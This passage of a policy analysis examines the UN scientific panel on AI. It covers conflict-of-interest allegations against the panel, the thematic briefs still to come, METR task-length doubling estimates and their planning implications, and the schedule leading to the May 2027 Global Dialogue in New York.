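A different objection concerned money. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone influenced the brief, and its text is unflattering to OpenAI. But a donor may also care how much attention a particular danger receives.

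The Panel also came close to the limits of its mandate, which excludes military AI, when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN, that phrase usually refers to states acting together against threats to peace. Two days after the brief's release, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, according to a photograph caption in Tucker and colleagues' article. The brief itself stays within the mandate, because a breach by agents at a private company is a civilian matter. But governments that insisted on excluding military AI will probably watch how often the co-chairs attend such meetings.

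### The briefs still to come

At a meeting in June, Ressa listed the subjects that the members were discussing, and the EU suggested nine of its own. Nobody had yet planned the September brief.

| Subject | Who raised it in June | Published by early December? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Ressa and the EU | No |
| Children and their safety | Ressa and the EU | No |
| Whether governance instruments work | Ressa | No |
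| Space, quantum technology, courts, financial markets | Ressa, as broader possibilities | No |
| Recent developments in AI | EU | Partly, in the September brief |
| Cybersecurity | EU | Partly, in the September brief |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | EU | No |
| Human rights due diligence (how companies check for abuses) | EU | No |
| Education | EU | No |
| Labour markets | EU | No |
| AI's contribution to development and well-being | EU | No |

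The Panel's website lists only the September brief. The two lists contain 14 subjects if Ressa's four broader possibilities are counted separately. The members published one brief in the five months after the preliminary report. At that rate, 14 briefs would take almost six years, about twice as long as the members' terms, so they will have to choose among the subjects.

There is a strong case for covering the environment next, because the preliminary report covered it least. The United Arab Emirates asked in June about data centres' use of water and energy, and hoped the subject would come up at the UN Water Conference in Abu Dhabi in December. A brief in November would have given the delegates there material to use.

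The EU also proposed that every brief cover AI's benefits. The first brief could hardly do so, given its subject. If the second is also about a danger, India will have more reason to complain that the Panel concentrates on risks.

### Why a yearly report falls behind

The members can plan the 2027 report around seven subjects, but they cannot know what AI will be able to do when the report comes out. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete show how much its abilities could change by then.

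The preliminary report and the New York Dialogue are ten months apart. At the preliminary report's doubling time of 4.6 months, that is about 2.17 doublings, or 4.5-fold growth. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives 2.78 doublings, or 6.9-fold growth.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in ten months | A ten-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | Preliminary report, longer trend | 2.9 times | 29 hours |
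| 4.6 months | Preliminary report, since October 2024 | 4.5 times | 45 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 6.9 times | 69 hours |

Suppose a labour ministry reads in July that agents can handle tasks that take a person about ten hours. If it plans with the slowest rate, it will expect agents to handle tasks of about three and a half working days by May. At the fastest rate, they would handle tasks of more than eight working days. A plan for retraining office workers that looks reasonable at the slowest rate could come far too late at the fastest.

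News coverage made the figures sound more settled than they were. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, reported that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months. The figures measure the length of tasks, which is not quite the same as complexity, since a long task can be simple. METR's latest estimate fell outside the four-to-seven-month range less than five months after the Panel published that range.

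These are projections, and progress could slow. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI can do in nursing or farming. METR has also added harder tasks, which may explain part of the change in the doubling time. But the direction is clear enough for planning, and the problem will get slightly worse once the reports are a full year apart. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year.

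Thematic briefs reduce the delay, but if the panel's members need two months to write one, the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows by about half in that time. The members could also keep a short page of the figures that change fastest and revise it every month or two, as they already promise to do with the brief. The annual report could then concentrate on what the figures mean.

Bengio told the Assembly in June that governments should also consider how much is at stake, because strong evidence will always arrive late. A government can wait for better studies of a small, reversible risk, but waiting is much more dangerous if the harm could be very large. The Panel can help by describing the stakes even where it cannot give a probability.

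### The route to New York

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations. The Korea Herald also reported Cha's appointment in *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

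South Korea's delegate had asked the Panel in June for a clear account of where AI stands, which existing rules already work and what the Dialogue's role should be. Cha now has some influence over that role himself.

The two co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must also lead the consultations on "common understandings". The Center on International Cooperation argues that they should use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" in these consultations. But the first Dialogue's co-chairs noted in their summary that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, and evidence can settle only some of these disagreements.

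The Panel's findings would be most useful before governments agree on wording. If the report comes out five days before the Dialogue, as in 2026, the consultations may be nearly over.

#### How much time is left

By 5 December 2026, 157 of the 306 days between the preliminary report and the second Dialogue had passed. A more careful process would take up most of the remaining 149.

If the Panel gave delegations four weeks to read the report, it would have to publish by 5 April. Translating the full text into all six UN languages and preparing it for publication might take another four weeks, so the members would need to sign off by 8 March. To allow three weeks for outside review and two for the members' replies, they would need to finish the draft by 1 February. If they started writing in early December, they would have about eight weeks, roughly what they had after Madrid.

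The panel has advantages this time, including an existing text, working groups that know each other and a list of gaps to fill. It may also have written a good deal already without announcing it. If not, it will probably have to shorten the review or the reading time.

#### Consultation and meetings

The Panel has become firmer about consulting outsiders. In June, Bengio spoke of "potentially" setting up a way to consult experts and others. The Panel now says on its preliminary report page that it will deepen its evidence through "consultations, engagement with the scientific community" and briefs. It does not appear to have announced how the consultations will work or issued a public call for evidence between October and early December.

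Several delegations had asked for something similar in June. Uganda wanted the Panel to use African data and expertise, Indonesia wanted more case studies from different regions, and the EU asked how institutions with few resources would be heard. An open call could help with all three requests. A researcher in Kampala, for example, could submit a local study that the members might never find in a major journal, though the members would still have to judge its quality.

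The Panel does not appear to have announced another in-person meeting, although Bengio called further ones "vital" when he asked governments for money in June. Most of the difficult choices about the 2027 report have to be made before drafting ends, so a meeting in January would help much more than one in April. A January meeting would also come just after a new Secretary-General succeeds Guterres and takes responsibility for the secretariat that organises such meetings.

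The co-chairs' next briefing to the General Assembly would be most useful in January or February, when delegates could point out missing subjects in time for the members to add them. The Philippines asked for regular exchanges of this kind.

#### The review in September 2027

The review of the Global Digital Compact comes four months after the Dialogue. In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the two as "coinciding", but the Assembly session that will hold the review does not begin until September. The Panel also says there that its reports and briefs will inform the review.

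Governments may also use the review to decide whether to continue the Panel, and the 2027 report will be their best evidence of what it can do. This gives the members a good reason to write it carefully, but it could also tempt them to avoid findings that powerful governments dislike.
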